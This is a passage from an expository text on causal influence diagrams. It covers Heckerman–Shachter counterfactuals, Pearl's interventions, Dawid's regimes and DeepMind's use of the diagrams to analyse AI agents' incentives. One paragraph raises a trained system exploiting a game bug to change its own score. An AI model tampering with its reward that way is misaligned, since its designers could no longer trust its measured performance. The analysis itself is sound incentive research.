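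Mapping variables require more probabilities. When one yes-or-no variable depends on another, an ordinary diagram needs two probabilities for that dependence, while the mapping variable needs three. In general, if a variable has c values and its causes have a combinations of values, its mapping variable can have up to c^a values. For a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes, that is 2^8 = 256 values.

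### A counterfactual query

Heckerman and Shachter use canonical form mainly to answer questions about what would have happened. Suppose the physician recommended the drug, and the patient took it and recovered. What is the probability that he would have recovered if she had advised against it?

The analyst makes a second copy of the decision and of every variable that responds to it. The first copy represents what happened, and the second represents what would have happened. The gene and the two mapping variables are not copied, because they are the same whatever the physician does. The analyst enters the observed recommendation, drug and recovery in the first copy and the opposite recommendation in the second. Any Bayesian network program can then compute the probability of recovery in the second copy.

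To do this by hand, the invented example needs probabilities for the mapping variables. Let 80% of gene carriers be compliers, 10% always takers and 10% never takers. For the rest, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. Nobody is a defier, which agrees with the earlier table. The reaction to the drug is independent of the reaction to advice once the gene is known. Two sets of figures for it are equally consistent with the earlier table:

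| | Helped | Hurt | Always cured | Never cured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A, gene | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Version A, no gene | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Version B, gene | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Version B, no gene | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The patient took the drug when advised to and recovered, so he is a complier or an always taker, and the drug either helped him or made no difference because he would have recovered anyway. In version A, the joint probabilities of the recommended outcome are:

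| | Helped | Always cured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complier | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Always taker | 0.07 | 0.09 |

These add up to 0.60. Under the opposite advice, only the compliers whom the drug helped would not have recovered, so the probability that the patient would still have recovered is (0.16 + 0.07 + 0.09) / 0.60 = 53%. For a new patient whom the physician advises against the drug, the probability of recovery is 37%. The probability is higher for the known patient because his recovery is evidence about what kind of patient he is.

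In version B, the answer falls to 40%. Both versions have the same ordinary influence diagram with the same tables, so the diagram isn't enough to answer the question. The value of information also differs. If a cure is worth 1 and anything else 0, recommending the drug is worth 0.65 in both versions. But in version B, 8% of patients are compliers whom the drug hurts. A physician who could identify them would gain 0.08 by advising them against it. Version A has no such patients, so the knowledge is worth nothing there.

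Both versions give the same best recommendation and the same expected utility for it. Heckerman and Shachter agree that the ordinary diagram is adequate for making decisions under uncertainty. They argue for canonical form because it can be used to answer counterfactual questions, such as those that arise in legal disputes.

### Causal claims only where they matter

The main benefit Heckerman and Shachter stress is that a decision maker can reason about cause locally. In the causal models of Judea Pearl and others, every dependence needs a causal explanation, either that one variable causes the other or that some chain of causes links them. In canonical form, only variables that respond to the decisions need such an explanation. The physician who recommends the drug has to say how her advice affects what the patient does, but not whether the gene makes people distrust doctors or merely tends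 to occur in families that do. An arrow from the gene to the patient's reaction records the dependence without implying a cause.

They also count the probabilities each model needs. The drug problem takes 13 in canonical form and 31 in Pearl's structural-equation model, which also specifies how each patient would behave with a different gene. This comparison overstates the saving a little. Balke and Pearl let the random terms of such a model depend on one another, and the model can then leave out the gene and needs only 15 probabilities. Leaving out unneeded causal claims seems the larger benefit of canonical form, since a wrong claim about the gene would do more harm than having to specify two extra probabilities.

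### The objection that causes shouldn't depend on choices

Under this definition, causal relationships can change when a new decision becomes available. If the only decision is what to recommend, the gene causes nothing. If a therapy that alters genes is invented, the gene becomes a cause of whether the patient takes the drug. Many people would say that the gene was a cause all along and the therapy only made it possible to act on it.

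Heckerman and Shachter reply that naming the decision makes causal claims clearer. One of their examples is the claim that gender causes breast cancer. Someone could believe that microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception would change both a person's gender and their risk of breast cancer, but that a sex-change operation at birth would leave the risk the same. Under these beliefs, gender is a cause with respect to the first decision but not the second, so the claim is ambiguous unless it names the decision. Their other example is a gas in a cylinder with a movable top. Placing weights on the top sets the pressure, which then determines the volume. Fixing the top in place sets the volume, which then determines the pressure. Nobody can do both at once, and the direction of causation depends on which one the experimenter does.

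Heckerman and Shachter add that the decisions need not be possible in practice. Anyone who wants to call the gene a cause today can imagine the therapy and call the gene a cause with respect to that decision. This answers the complaint about the gene, but it also brings the definition closer to the traditional view. Heckerman and Shachter prove that if the analyst imagines a separate decision that sets each variable and nothing else, the definition gives a version of Pearl's model. Defining cause relative to decisions then matters mainly when a variable can be changed in more than one way, as with gender.

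Another objection is that nobody can observe whether a variable is unresponsive, since that depends on whether its value would have been the same under another choice. Heckerman and Shachter assume that people can easily answer such questions, and say that in their experience decision makers are comfortable with them. The statistician Philip Dawid has spent decades developing an approach that also uses graphs and decision nodes but, as Ilya Shpitser notes in his *Comment on* Dawid's foundations (2022), avoids mentioning counterfactual quantities. No record of which patients received which advice, took the drug and recovered could distinguish Version A from Version B, because both predict the same frequencies. Someone who distrusts untestable distinctions can drop mapping variables and still choose the best recommendation, but she can't say how likely this patient was to recover without the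 drug.

### The value of control

In the 2010 chapter, written for a volume in honour of Pearl, Shachter and Heckerman use these definitions to sort out what decision analysts mean by the value of control. Consultants, like the team in the Diagnostics case, compute it as the gain from setting a variable at its best level. Shachter and Heckerman distinguish three quantities:

- **The value of do** is the gain from setting the variable to its best value, whatever its usual causes would have made it.
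- **The value of control** is the gain from choosing the best mapping variable, that is, how the variable depends on its parents.
- **The value of revelation** is how much better off the decision maker is if she merely learns that the variable has its best value.

The physician's problem shows how the value of do can differ from the value of revelation, if the disease D causes the pathological state P. Her expected value is 7.988 when she can see only the symptom. If she could remove P from every patient, 10% would still have the disease, and never treating would be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.10. The value of do is therefore 1.112. If she instead learned that a patient didn't have P, the probability of disease would fall to 0.0255, and not treating would be worth 9.771. The value of revelation is therefore 1.783. It is higher because a patient found not to have P is less likely to have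 the disease, while removing P doesn't affect the disease. The value of control is also 1.112, since she can do no better than remove P from everyone, whether or not they have the disease.

In other problems the value of control is much higher than the value of do. Suppose a company sees a forecast of demand before choosing its inventory. Forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" is worth nothing, because the forecast would then carry no information. Controlling how the forecast depends on demand could make it perfectly accurate, which would be worth as much as clairvoyance about demand.

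The three values are equal if the variable has no parents, or if the variable d-separates its parents from the decision maker's utility. For example, if exposure to a germ affects health only by causing infection, the three values for infection are the same. The physician's problem does not meet this condition because the disease affects her utility directly as well as through P. An analyst who treats each uncertainty as a separate node without parents can ignore the differences among the three values.

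All three calculations assume that the intervention acts only on the chosen variable. Shachter and Heckerman use W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* to show how this assumption can fail. In the story, a man wishes for money and receives it through the death of his son. He had valued a decision that affected only his wealth, but his wish also affected his family. The assumption also fails when a software upgrade meant only to fix bugs introduces new ones.

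## Intervention variables and the difference between seeing and setting

To value removing the pathological state P from every patient, an analyst must know which of the diagram's probabilities would change. Pearl published a general rule for this in the early 1990s. He illustrates the problem with a barometer that one person reads and another squeezes until it shows the same reading. Conditioning on the reading with Bayes' rule gives both people the same probability of a storm, although only the observer has any evidence of one.

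### Adding a parent for the intervention

Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a 1994 paper that went online later, gives a chance node X an extra parent F, the intervention variable. F is "idle" if nobody interferes with X, and do(x′) if someone forces X to take the value x′. The table for X then has two parts:

- If F is idle, X has its usual distribution given its other parents.
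- If F = do(x′), X equals x′ with probability 1, whatever its other parents are.

In the physician's problem, the only other parent of P is the disease D, so the new table is:

| Value of F | Probability of P with D | Probability of P without D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| idle | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| do(present) | 1 | 1 |
| do(absent) | 0 | 0 |

All the other tables stay as they were. To find the effect of an intervention, the analyst conditions on F in the ordinary way:

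Pr(d, p, s | F) = Pr(d) × Pr(p | d, F) × Pr(s | p).

If F = do(absent), the middle factor is 1 when P is absent and 0 when it is present, so only the product of the other two factors remains. The same argument works for any network:

Pr(x1, …, xn | do(X_i = x′)) = Π Pr(x_j | parents of X_j), over all j except i, if x_i = x′, and 0 otherwise.

Setting X_i to x′ gives the truncated factorisation, which is the usual product with the factor for X_i left out. Dropping the factor amounts to deleting the arrows into X_i from its usual causes. An analyst who has the joint distribution can instead divide it by Pr(x′ | parents of X_i).

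Pearl used do(X = x) in a 1992 paper with Moisés Goldszmidt, wrote set(X = x) in the 1993 article that introduced the intervention variable, and later settled on do(X = x). Fienberg conjectured the formula in a seminar in 1991, according to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who published a more general version in 1993.

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, derives the same formula without F. Each variable is a function of its parents and a random disturbance, x = f(parents, ε), and an intervention replaces that function with a constant. The economists Strotz and Wold proposed "wiping out" equations in this way in 1960. The two derivations give the same probabilities, but the functions contain more information than the probabilities, and Pearl and Dawid disagree about whether to use it.

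### Seeing that P is absent and making it absent

The value of do and the value of revelation differ for P because making it absent and seeing that it is absent change the joint probabilities of D and P in different ways:

| | Before | After seeing that P is absent | After making P absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D and P | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| P without D | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| D without P | 0.020 | 0.0255 | 0.10 |
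| Neither | 0.765 | 0.9745 | 0.90 |

A physician who sees that a patient doesn't have P rules out the top two rows and divides the probabilities in the other two by their sum, 0.785. If she removes P instead, she rules nobody out. The 8% of patients who had both D and P still have D, along with the 2% who had D alone. Leaving the patient untreated is best in both cases, with an expected utility of 9.771 after seeing that P is absent and 9.10 after removing it.

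The probability of the symptom is 0.20 whether the physician finds P absent or removes it. Pearl shows that observing X and setting X have the same effect on Y if X d-separates its parents from Y, as P d-separates D from the symptom. He also shows that setting X can change the probabilities only of X's descendants, so the probability of the disease stays at 10% when she removes P. If she already knew whether the patient had the disease, it would not matter to her whether P was absent naturally or because she had removed it.

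The truncated factorisation requires the probability of X given its parents, which researchers may not have if they can't observe one of the parents. Sometimes they can still find the effect. In Pearl's 1995 example, an unobserved gene may both cause cancer and make people crave nicotine, and smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. The gene doesn't affect tar except through smoking, so the link between smoking and tar in ordinary records is causal. Among people who smoke equally, the amount of tar is unrelated to the gene, so the records also show what tar does to cancer. With x for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer, the two steps combine into

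Pr(y | do(x)) = Σ_z Pr(z | x) × Σ_x′ Pr(y | x′, z) × Pr(x′).

Pearl calls the conditions for this formula the front-door criterion. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) extends it and still defines an intervention by the truncated factorisation.

### A possible decision at every variable

An intervention variable behaves like a decision node. Nothing in the diagram affects it, and its probabilities don't matter, because every calculation fixes its value first. Pearl gives it an arbitrary distribution, as Cooper did when he turned decisions into chance nodes. If an analyst adds an intervention variable to every chance node, a causal network becomes an influence diagram with a possible decision at each variable. Heckerman and Shachter show that the translation works in both directions. An ordinary chance variable is one whose intervention variable is always idle, and a decision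 is one whose intervention variable can never be idle.

Pearl wanted to avoid drawing all these decisions. In a standard influence diagram, each action the analyst foresees needs its own node and probabilities, which is awkward for someone diagnosing a circuit, who might replace any component. Standard decision theory also lets each action have a separate distribution, so knowing what happens under A and what happens under B is not enough to determine what happens under both, but a causal network is enough to determine this. Each of the physician's three chance variables can be left idle or set to either of its two values, which gives 27 combinations, and the five original probabilities are enough to calculate the distribution under each.

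These calculations are only as good as the direction of the arrows. The physician's diagram has the same joint distribution whether the arrow runs D → P or P → D. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) puts the general point this way: two causal models can generate the same distribution, so predicting an intervention takes more information than the distribution contains. Suppose the physician can also choose the value of F, the intervention variable for P, before she sees the symptom. Her best expected utility under each choice is:

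| Choice for F | With D → P | With P → D, read as a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| idle | 7.988 | 7.988 |
| do(present) | 6.400 | 7.488 |
| do(absent) | 9.100 | 9.771 |
| Gain from the best choice | 1.112 | 1.783 |

The two diagrams agree only when no one intervenes. In the reversed diagram, P has no parents, so setting P cuts no arrows and D still follows its conditional probability table, which gives a 2.5% probability of disease when P is absent. If the disease causes P, this diagram overstates the gain from controlling P by 60%. Suppose removing P carried a penalty of 1.5 units of utility. A physician who relied on the reversed diagram would remove P, and her expected utility would be 7.6 instead of 7.988.

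### What an intervention must leave alone

F's only arrow goes to X, so an action counts as an intervention on X only if it affects other variables solely through X. Heckerman and Shachter object that Pearl treats this kind of intervention as a basic notion, although recognising one already takes causal knowledge. They imagine testing whether wealth makes people happy by giving someone a large sum of stolen money and telling him where it came from. This is an intervention on wealth if he doesn't mind that, but for most people it isn't, because knowing that the money is stolen affects their happiness directly.

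The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman raised a related objection about obesity. Obese people can lose weight through diet or exercise, and the effect on mortality may depend on which they choose, so they argued that "the effect of setting obesity" has no definite value. Pearl replied on his blog that the expression refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention and doesn't depend on the method. This makes the quantity well defined, but a doctor still has to decide whether any available treatment comes close to that intervention. An analyst who doubts that any does can give diet and exercise their own decision nodes, with arrows to weight and to whatever else they affect.

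### Dawid's regimes

Dawid kept the intervention variable and built an approach on it. His 2002 paper, *Influence Diagrams for Causal Modelling and Inference*, took the diagrams from decision analysis. In a 2020 talk, *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, he suggested renaming statistical causality "assisted decision making".

Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, starts with a man who has a headache and wonders whether to take aspirin. He needs a probability distribution for how long the headache will last under each choice, and then picks the choice with the smaller expected loss. Statisticians must estimate those distributions, often from records of people who chose for themselves. If people take aspirin only for bad headaches, the records may make aspirin look useless.

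Dawid calls the different ways in which data can arise "regimes". Here there are three: someone imposes aspirin, someone imposes no aspirin, or nobody intervenes. The regime indicator F_X records which one is in force. It has no probability distribution and only labels which distribution the analyst is talking about, like a parameter in statistics. There is no confounding if

Y ⊥ F_X | X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, once the analyst knows which treatment a person had, the distribution of the outcome Y is the same whether someone imposed the treatment or the person chose it.

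The physician's records would fail this test if she treated every patient with the symptom and no one else. Her treated patients would have an average utility of 5.76, but if she treated everyone the average would be 4.83, because patients without the symptom do worse under treatment. The condition does hold once the symptom is known, so she could in principle average the results for treated patients with and without it, weighted by how common the symptom is. But her records contain no treated patients without the symptom. Truncated factorisation has the same difficulty, since it would divide by a probability of zero. The 2026 front-door paper excludes such cases by assuming that every combination of values has a positive probability.

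Since F_X is not random, the statement above is not ordinary conditional independence. Dawid reports that the usual rules for deriving one independence from another still work, provided that no non-random variable appears on the left-hand side of a premise or a conclusion. Constantinou and Dawid develop the theory in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015). One of their examples compares an ineffective drug with a placebo. Nobody takes the drug under the placebo regime, so the outcome given the drug has no definite distribution there. For the extended independence to hold, it is enough that one set of conditional distributions fits both regimes.

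Some of Dawid's own proofs in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) assume a "fictitious" independence between regime indicators, which the extended theory does not define. In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023), Richardson and Robins agree that this step falls outside the theory, but find that his conclusions are correct because of the special form of the indicators.

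The two versions of the physician's diagram are no longer equivalent once they include the regime indicator F. In F → P ← D, P is a collider, so D ⊥ F, which means the disease is equally common in every regime. In F → P → D, P is the middle of a chain, so D ⊥ F | P, which means the disease is equally common in every regime among patients with the same value of P. If an intervention makes P absent, the probability of disease is 10% under the first diagram and 2.5% under the second.

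### Should the intervention variables be visible?

Pearl stopped drawing intervention variables soon after he introduced them. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) argues that they clutter the graph, because anyone who knows which way the arrows go can work out the effect of an intervention without them. Dawid's independence statements cannot come from observed data alone, since reversing the arrows of an ordinary graph can leave its independences unchanged while changing what an intervention does. Whoever writes them down must therefore already have a causal picture in mind. Pearl thinks people store this picture as knowledge of which variables "listen to" which others. He says that after 37 years of using Dawid's notation, he still can't tell from a list of independence statements whether he has left something out, but he can tell from a graph.

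In his reply, Dawid (2022) accepts the point about reversed arrows but denies that it applies to him. He starts from a graph that already includes the indicators, rather than adding them to a graph of observed independences, so his causal assumptions are explicit from the beginning. In his view, Pearl's graph contains the same indicators without showing them, which makes it easier to leave the assumptions unexamined.

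If every variable has an indicator, the two graphs contain the same information, and choosing between them is a matter of convenience. They differ when some interventions make no sense. Dawid can leave out the indicator for a variable that nobody could set, while Pearl's graph implies a claim about every variable. Pearl considers this an advantage because he wants to be able to say that the moon causes tides without imagining that someone moves the moon. Dawid agrees that such causes need a better account and suggests looking for relationships that stay the same across different settings, such as hospitals or cities. A clinical test whose error rates are the same for everyone would be an example.

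Dawid's approach has had less influence than Pearl's. In his 2022 reply to Shpitser, Dawid says he has been advocating his approach for over 20 years, to disappointingly little effect.

### The dispute over counterfactuals

The main disagreement concerns questions about what would have happened to a particular person. Dawid uses the aspirin problem to explain why he distrusts them. Let Y be the logarithm of the time a headache lasts, and suppose Y = μ_X + E_X, where X is 0 without aspirin and 1 with it. The random errors E_0 and E_1 each have variance σ², and their correlation is ρ. The effect on one person is the difference between his outcomes with and without aspirin, and its variance across people is 2(1 − ρ)σ². Nobody can have the same headache both with and without aspirin, so data on headache durations cannot reveal ρ.

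Suppose that aspirin lowers the average of Y by 0.5 and σ is 1. If the correlation ρ is 1, aspirin shortens everyone's headache by the same proportion. If ρ is 0 and the errors are normally distributed, it makes 36% of headaches longer. No experiment that gives each person one treatment can tell these two cases apart, as with the two versions of the drug example. Dawid calls conclusions that depend only on the two outcome distributions "sheep" and conclusions that depend on a quantity such as ρ "goats". He worries that someone with a fully specified model will calculate a goat without noticing that an equally well-supported model gives a different answer.

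Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies to Dawid that science is full of statements about unobserved cases. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current, although nobody can pass two currents through it at once. Pearl distinguishes two questions. "Will aspirin help my headache?" concerns the difference between two probabilities. "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" concerns the probability that the headache would have persisted without aspirin, given that I took aspirin and the headache went away. He challenges Dawid to express the second question without counterfactuals.

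An experiment can put bounds on the answer to the second question. Suppose that in a randomised trial 80% of headaches go away with aspirin and 50% without it. Then at least 30% of people would recover with aspirin but not without it, and at most 50% would, because the other 50% would recover anyway. So for someone who took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the headache would have stayed without it is between 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 and 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. If aspirin never prevents a headache from going away, the probability is exactly 0.375. Pearl calls this assumption monotonicity and points out that data can sometimes refute it. These figures are consistent with it but don't establish it.

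Pearl also argues that the question is testable. If a person's reaction to aspirin stays the same over time, researchers can find people whose headaches went away after aspirin and see how many find that their next headache persists without it. He says that if an assumption about counterfactuals affects any practical conclusion, later experience will show whether it was right, and if it affects none, it is harmless. He compares Dawid's restriction to banning division to prevent division by zero.

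The repeated trial is a good answer for headaches, but it doesn't need counterfactual language. An influence diagram can include a chance node for how a person reacts to aspirin, with arrows to the outcomes of both headaches. The outcome of the first headache is then ordinary evidence about the second. Pearl objects that this approach needs a detailed model over time for every set of observations. That is a drawback, but the assumption that reactions don't change is itself a model over time.

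Dawid concedes that some form of counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable for finding the cause of an observed outcome, as courts have to do. He objects to using structural functions for such questions without justifying them. He questions, for example, whether the error terms should be the same in the real and the hypothetical case. Pearl has also kept his position. *Causal inference in statistics*, his 2009 survey, lists counterfactual analysis first among the four advances on which the field's results rest. In 2022 he wrote that Dawid's framework excludes personalised decisions and much of the study of how causes work through intermediate steps.

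The disagreement matters most for events that cannot be repeated. If the aspirin figures came from a lawsuit over a single recovery or death, the probability that the drug made the difference would lie between 0.375 and 0.625. A civil court that applies the "more likely than not" standard needs to know whether that probability is above 0.5, and the aspirin trial cannot settle that.

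## Causal influence diagrams as models of agents

Howard, Matheson and the consultants who followed them drew influence diagrams to advise clients on decisions. Since 2019, Tom Everitt and other researchers at DeepMind have drawn diagrams in which the decision maker is a machine learning system, to predict what it will do once its designers have trained it to pursue some objective. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) sets out the definitions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) write that they "invert the perspective" of the earlier work in decision analysis.

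An influence diagram used to predict an agent's behaviour has almost the same nodes and tables as one used to advise a client, but the analyst has to assume more. An adviser does not have to assume that the client is rational, because the client can ignore the advice. To make a prediction, the analyst computes the best policy and assumes that the system will follow it. Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2019 that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defended it as the limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. On that defence, the diagrams are a better guide to the behaviour that training pushes a system towards than to what a partly trained system will do.

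An analyst knows a trained system's objective and inputs, which she rarely knows for a person. An outsider may never find out what a university's admissions office is trying to achieve, but whoever trains an admissions program has chosen both its objective and its inputs.

Cognitive scientists had already used the diagrams to explain human behaviour. The 2021 paper credits Jern and Kemp (2011) and Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) with drawing influence diagrams with causal arrows to model how rational agents decide. To define intention, Kleiman-Weiner's group asked which outcomes a person means to bring about, and tested this by hypothetically deleting nodes from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues find this definition more refined than their own closest concept in one respect, because it picks out only the outcomes that determine what the best policy does. However, they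 say it lacks a proper formal statement.

### The definition and the calorie example

The 2019 definition of a causal influence diagram (CID) has two parts, a graph and a model. A CID graph is a causal graph, so an outside intervention on a node affects its descendants but never its ancestors. Each node is a decision, utility, or chance node. A CID model adds a finite set of values for each node and, for each node except the decisions, a probability distribution given its parents. A policy supplies each decision's distribution and, as in a LIMID, can use only that decision's parents in the graph.

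These diagrams differ little from Howard and Matheson's, except that every arrow must be causal. The 2019 paper also lets utility nodes have children, which makes it easier to draw a process with a reward at every step. The 2021 paper goes back to utility nodes without children and covers only diagrams with a single decision. Such diagrams can still represent a process with many steps, because the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision.

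The running example in the 2019 paper is a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on her physical activity, but the system receives only a step count from her fitness tracker. The arrows run from physical activity to step count, from step count to the recommendation, and from both activity and the recommendation to fitness. Like the physician's problem, this one has a hidden cause, a visible sign and a choice.

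Later versions of the diagram add more nodes. The tracker's firmware affects the step count, an estimate of walking distance depends only on the step count, and exercise makes gym clothes dirty. Each arrow is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the node at its tail. For example, dirty clothes are evidence of exercise, but no arrow runs from them to fitness, because dirtying the clothes without exercising would not make anyone fitter.

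### How a policy completes the model

The paper gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that 30% of users are active, and that the tracker shows a high step count for 90% of active users and 20% of the others. The fitness scores are:

| | High intake | Low intake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active user | 10 | 4 |
| Inactive user | 2 | 8 |

Now suppose that users learn to shake the tracker until it shows a high step count. What happens to their fitness? The CID model alone cannot settle this, because the step count affects fitness only through the recommendation, and nothing in the model determines how the recommendation depends on the step count. With a policy, the question has an answer:

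| Policy | Average fitness, nobody intervenes | Average fitness, step count forced high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High intake if the step count is high, otherwise low | 7.58 | 4.40 |
| Always low | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| Always high | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Low intake if the step count is high, otherwise high | 3.62 | 6.80 |

Once the policy supplies the one missing distribution, the diagram is an ordinary causal network, and an analyst can intervene on any node, including the recommendation, by dropping that node's factor from the product. If someone overrides the system and recommends a high intake to every user, the policy's factor drops out, so average fitness is 4.40 whatever the policy was. Average fitness is 7.27 among the users to whom the best policy would have recommended a high intake anyway.

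In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues replace the distributions with functions and noise, and call the result a structural causal influence model. Each chance or utility node becomes a function of its parents and its own random term, and these terms are independent of one another. A policy is also a function, of the observations and a random term. They need this model because some of their questions involve two values of a decision at once, such as whether a user would click on the post she was shown if a different post had shaped her opinions. Two sets of functions can produce the same distributions but give different answers to such a question, as in the two versions of the drug example. Fixing the noise terms keeps the user the same while the analyst varies the post. Dawid had proposed this kind of model in 2002 as a "functional influence diagram", although he objects to forcing an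 analyst to specify functions she may know nothing about. His objection applies fully to a user's opinions, but it has less weight for the parts of the model that are software, because the designers can read those functions from the code.

### How many of the arrows must be causal

Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 definition of a causal influence diagram requires less, only that the diagram correctly represent how variables respond to the decisions. In the calorie example, only fitness responds to the recommendation, so the arrow between activity and step count can point either way, as could the arrow between D and P in the physician's problem.

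The reversed diagram is not reliable for predicting the effects of interventions on the user. Suppose a campaign makes every user active while the system keeps the best policy from the table. Average fitness rises from 7.58 to 9.40, because most of the new exercisers get high step counts and then a high intake. An analyst who took the reversed arrow, from step count to activity, as causal would assume that the campaign leaves step counts unchanged and predict that average fitness falls to 6.46.

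A diagram can also meet the weaker condition but omit a causal link downstream of a decision. An example in an appendix to the 2021 paper can be adapted to the calorie problem by adding one node. Suppose the user always eats exactly what the system recommends, and what she eats affects her fitness. A diagram with arrows from the recommendation to the meal and from the recommendation to fitness, but none from the meal to fitness, gives the right distribution under every policy. It also meets Heckerman and Shachter's condition. But it implies that replacing her meal with another would not affect her fitness.

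To handle both cases, Heckerman and Shachter add a decision that sets the variable in question. Adding one for every node makes every arrow causal. Everitt and colleagues say that the full causal reading lets them skip this step and ask about any node.

Which reading is better depends on who makes the decision. A client can act only through the decisions in the diagram, and the weaker reading spares the analyst from making causal claims about everything else. A trained system may find ways to act that its designers left out of the diagram. The 2019 paper cites a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in *Super Mario World* makes the game run arbitrary code, which a learning system could in principle use to change its own score. An analyst worried about this needs to know what would happen if the system gained control of a node that no arrow from its decisions reaches, and she cannot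 work that out from the weaker reading.

### Interventions before and after the system chooses its policy

The campaign made every user active after the system had learned its policy. If the designers had then retrained the system, it would have learned to recommend a high intake to everyone, and average fitness would have been 10.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call a change that the decision maker cannot adapt to "post-policy" and one that it can adapt to "pre-policy". For a post-policy intervention, the analyst finds the best policy for the original problem and then changes the model. For a pre-policy intervention, she changes the model first and then finds the best policy. The order can matter a great deal:

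| Change | Fitness if the policy stays the same | Fitness if the system adapts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.58 | 7.58 |
| Every user becomes active | 9.40 | 10.00 |
| The step count is always high | 4.40 | 6.80 |
| A firmware bug swaps high and low | 3.62 | 7.58 |

The firmware bug loses no information, so a retrained system recovers completely by reading the step count backwards. A tracker stuck on high loses information, so the best a retrained system can do is recommend a low intake to everyone.

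Pearl's interventions on ordinary causal networks correspond to post-policy interventions. His networks contain no node whose distribution is chosen in response to the rest of the model, so he did not need to distinguish pre-policy from post-policy interventions. Standard game theory does not represent this distinction explicitly either.

When the system can adapt, a question may have more than one answer. A system trained while the tracker is stuck on high never sees a low step count, so every rule for low counts does equally well in training. If somebody then repairs the tracker, average fitness could be 6.80 or 3.62, depending on which rule the system ended up with. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer as a set, with one member for each policy that a rational decision maker might have chosen. An analyst can report the whole set or its highest and lowest values.

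### Mechanism nodes

An ordinary CID has no node for the policy, so it cannot show what the policy would adapt to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives every node an extra parent, called its mechanism node, which fixes how the node depends on its other parents. For a chance or utility node, the mechanism node holds the conditional distribution, and for a decision it holds the policy. Dawid had drawn parents of this kind in 2002, and later papers added arrows between mechanism nodes. An arrow into a decision's mechanism node means that the system would choose a different policy if the mechanism at the arrow's tail changed.

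In the graph, an intervention on a mechanism node comes before the policy, and one on an ordinary node comes after it. Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of a task that repeats many times. A mechanism intervention changes every round, so the learner can adjust, while an ordinary intervention changes a single round after the learning is over.

Discovering Agents gives the example of a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Now suppose the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1. A mouse that has had many rounds to learn this chooses left and still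 succeeds 70% of the time, while a mouse that keeps choosing right succeeds 30% of the time. The mechanism graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for getting the cheese to the mouse's policy. It also has an arrow to the policy from the mechanism for the mouse's position, because a mouse that slid the wrong way most of the time should also change direction.

An analyst can use the ordinary diagram to work out which of these arrows are possible. She adds a new parent to a node and checks whether the decision and its parents d-separate the new parent from the utility downstream of the decision. If they do, the policy need not respond to that node's mechanism. In the calorie example, the best policy can depend on how common activity is, how the tracker works and how fitness depends on intake. If the system also receives the estimate of walking distance, the best policy does not depend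 on how the tracker calculates that estimate, because the system already has the step count.

This test assumes that the system does the best it can in every situation, including ones that never arise. Hammond and colleagues allow other assumptions about how decision makers choose, which can change the arrows. Suppose the system could see directly whether a user is active. Its best recommendation for each kind of user would not depend on how common that kind is. But if the system only has to do well on average and every user is active, any recommendation for inactive users is as good as any other. The set of best policies then depends on how common activity is, so the graph needs the extra arrow.

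### Using mechanism nodes to find the agent

So far, the analyst has decided in advance which node is the decision. Kenton and colleagues use mechanism nodes to test that choice. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

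The test changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond. It then separates what the agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so position is only a means. The mouse's response to a change in the chance of getting cheese doesn't depend on any further effect of the cheese, so getting the cheese is the utility. If the mouse's choice had no effect on its position, the mouse would not respond to anything, which shows that the choice is a decision made for its effects.

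Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that the agent always chooses optimally, that it breaks ties in a fixed order, and that the experimenter can set the mechanisms freely in a way the agent can learn about. These assumptions are realistic for a small simulation that someone can run thousands of times, but much less so for a system that deals with people.

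What counts as an agent depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. A thermostat would keep turning on the heater in a cold room even if the heater had started to cool the room, so it is not an agent on its own. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The trained policy is frozen and generally does not adapt, but the training process does. The calorie system is an example. With the firmware bug, the deployed system scores 3.62, and only retraining brings it back to 7.58.

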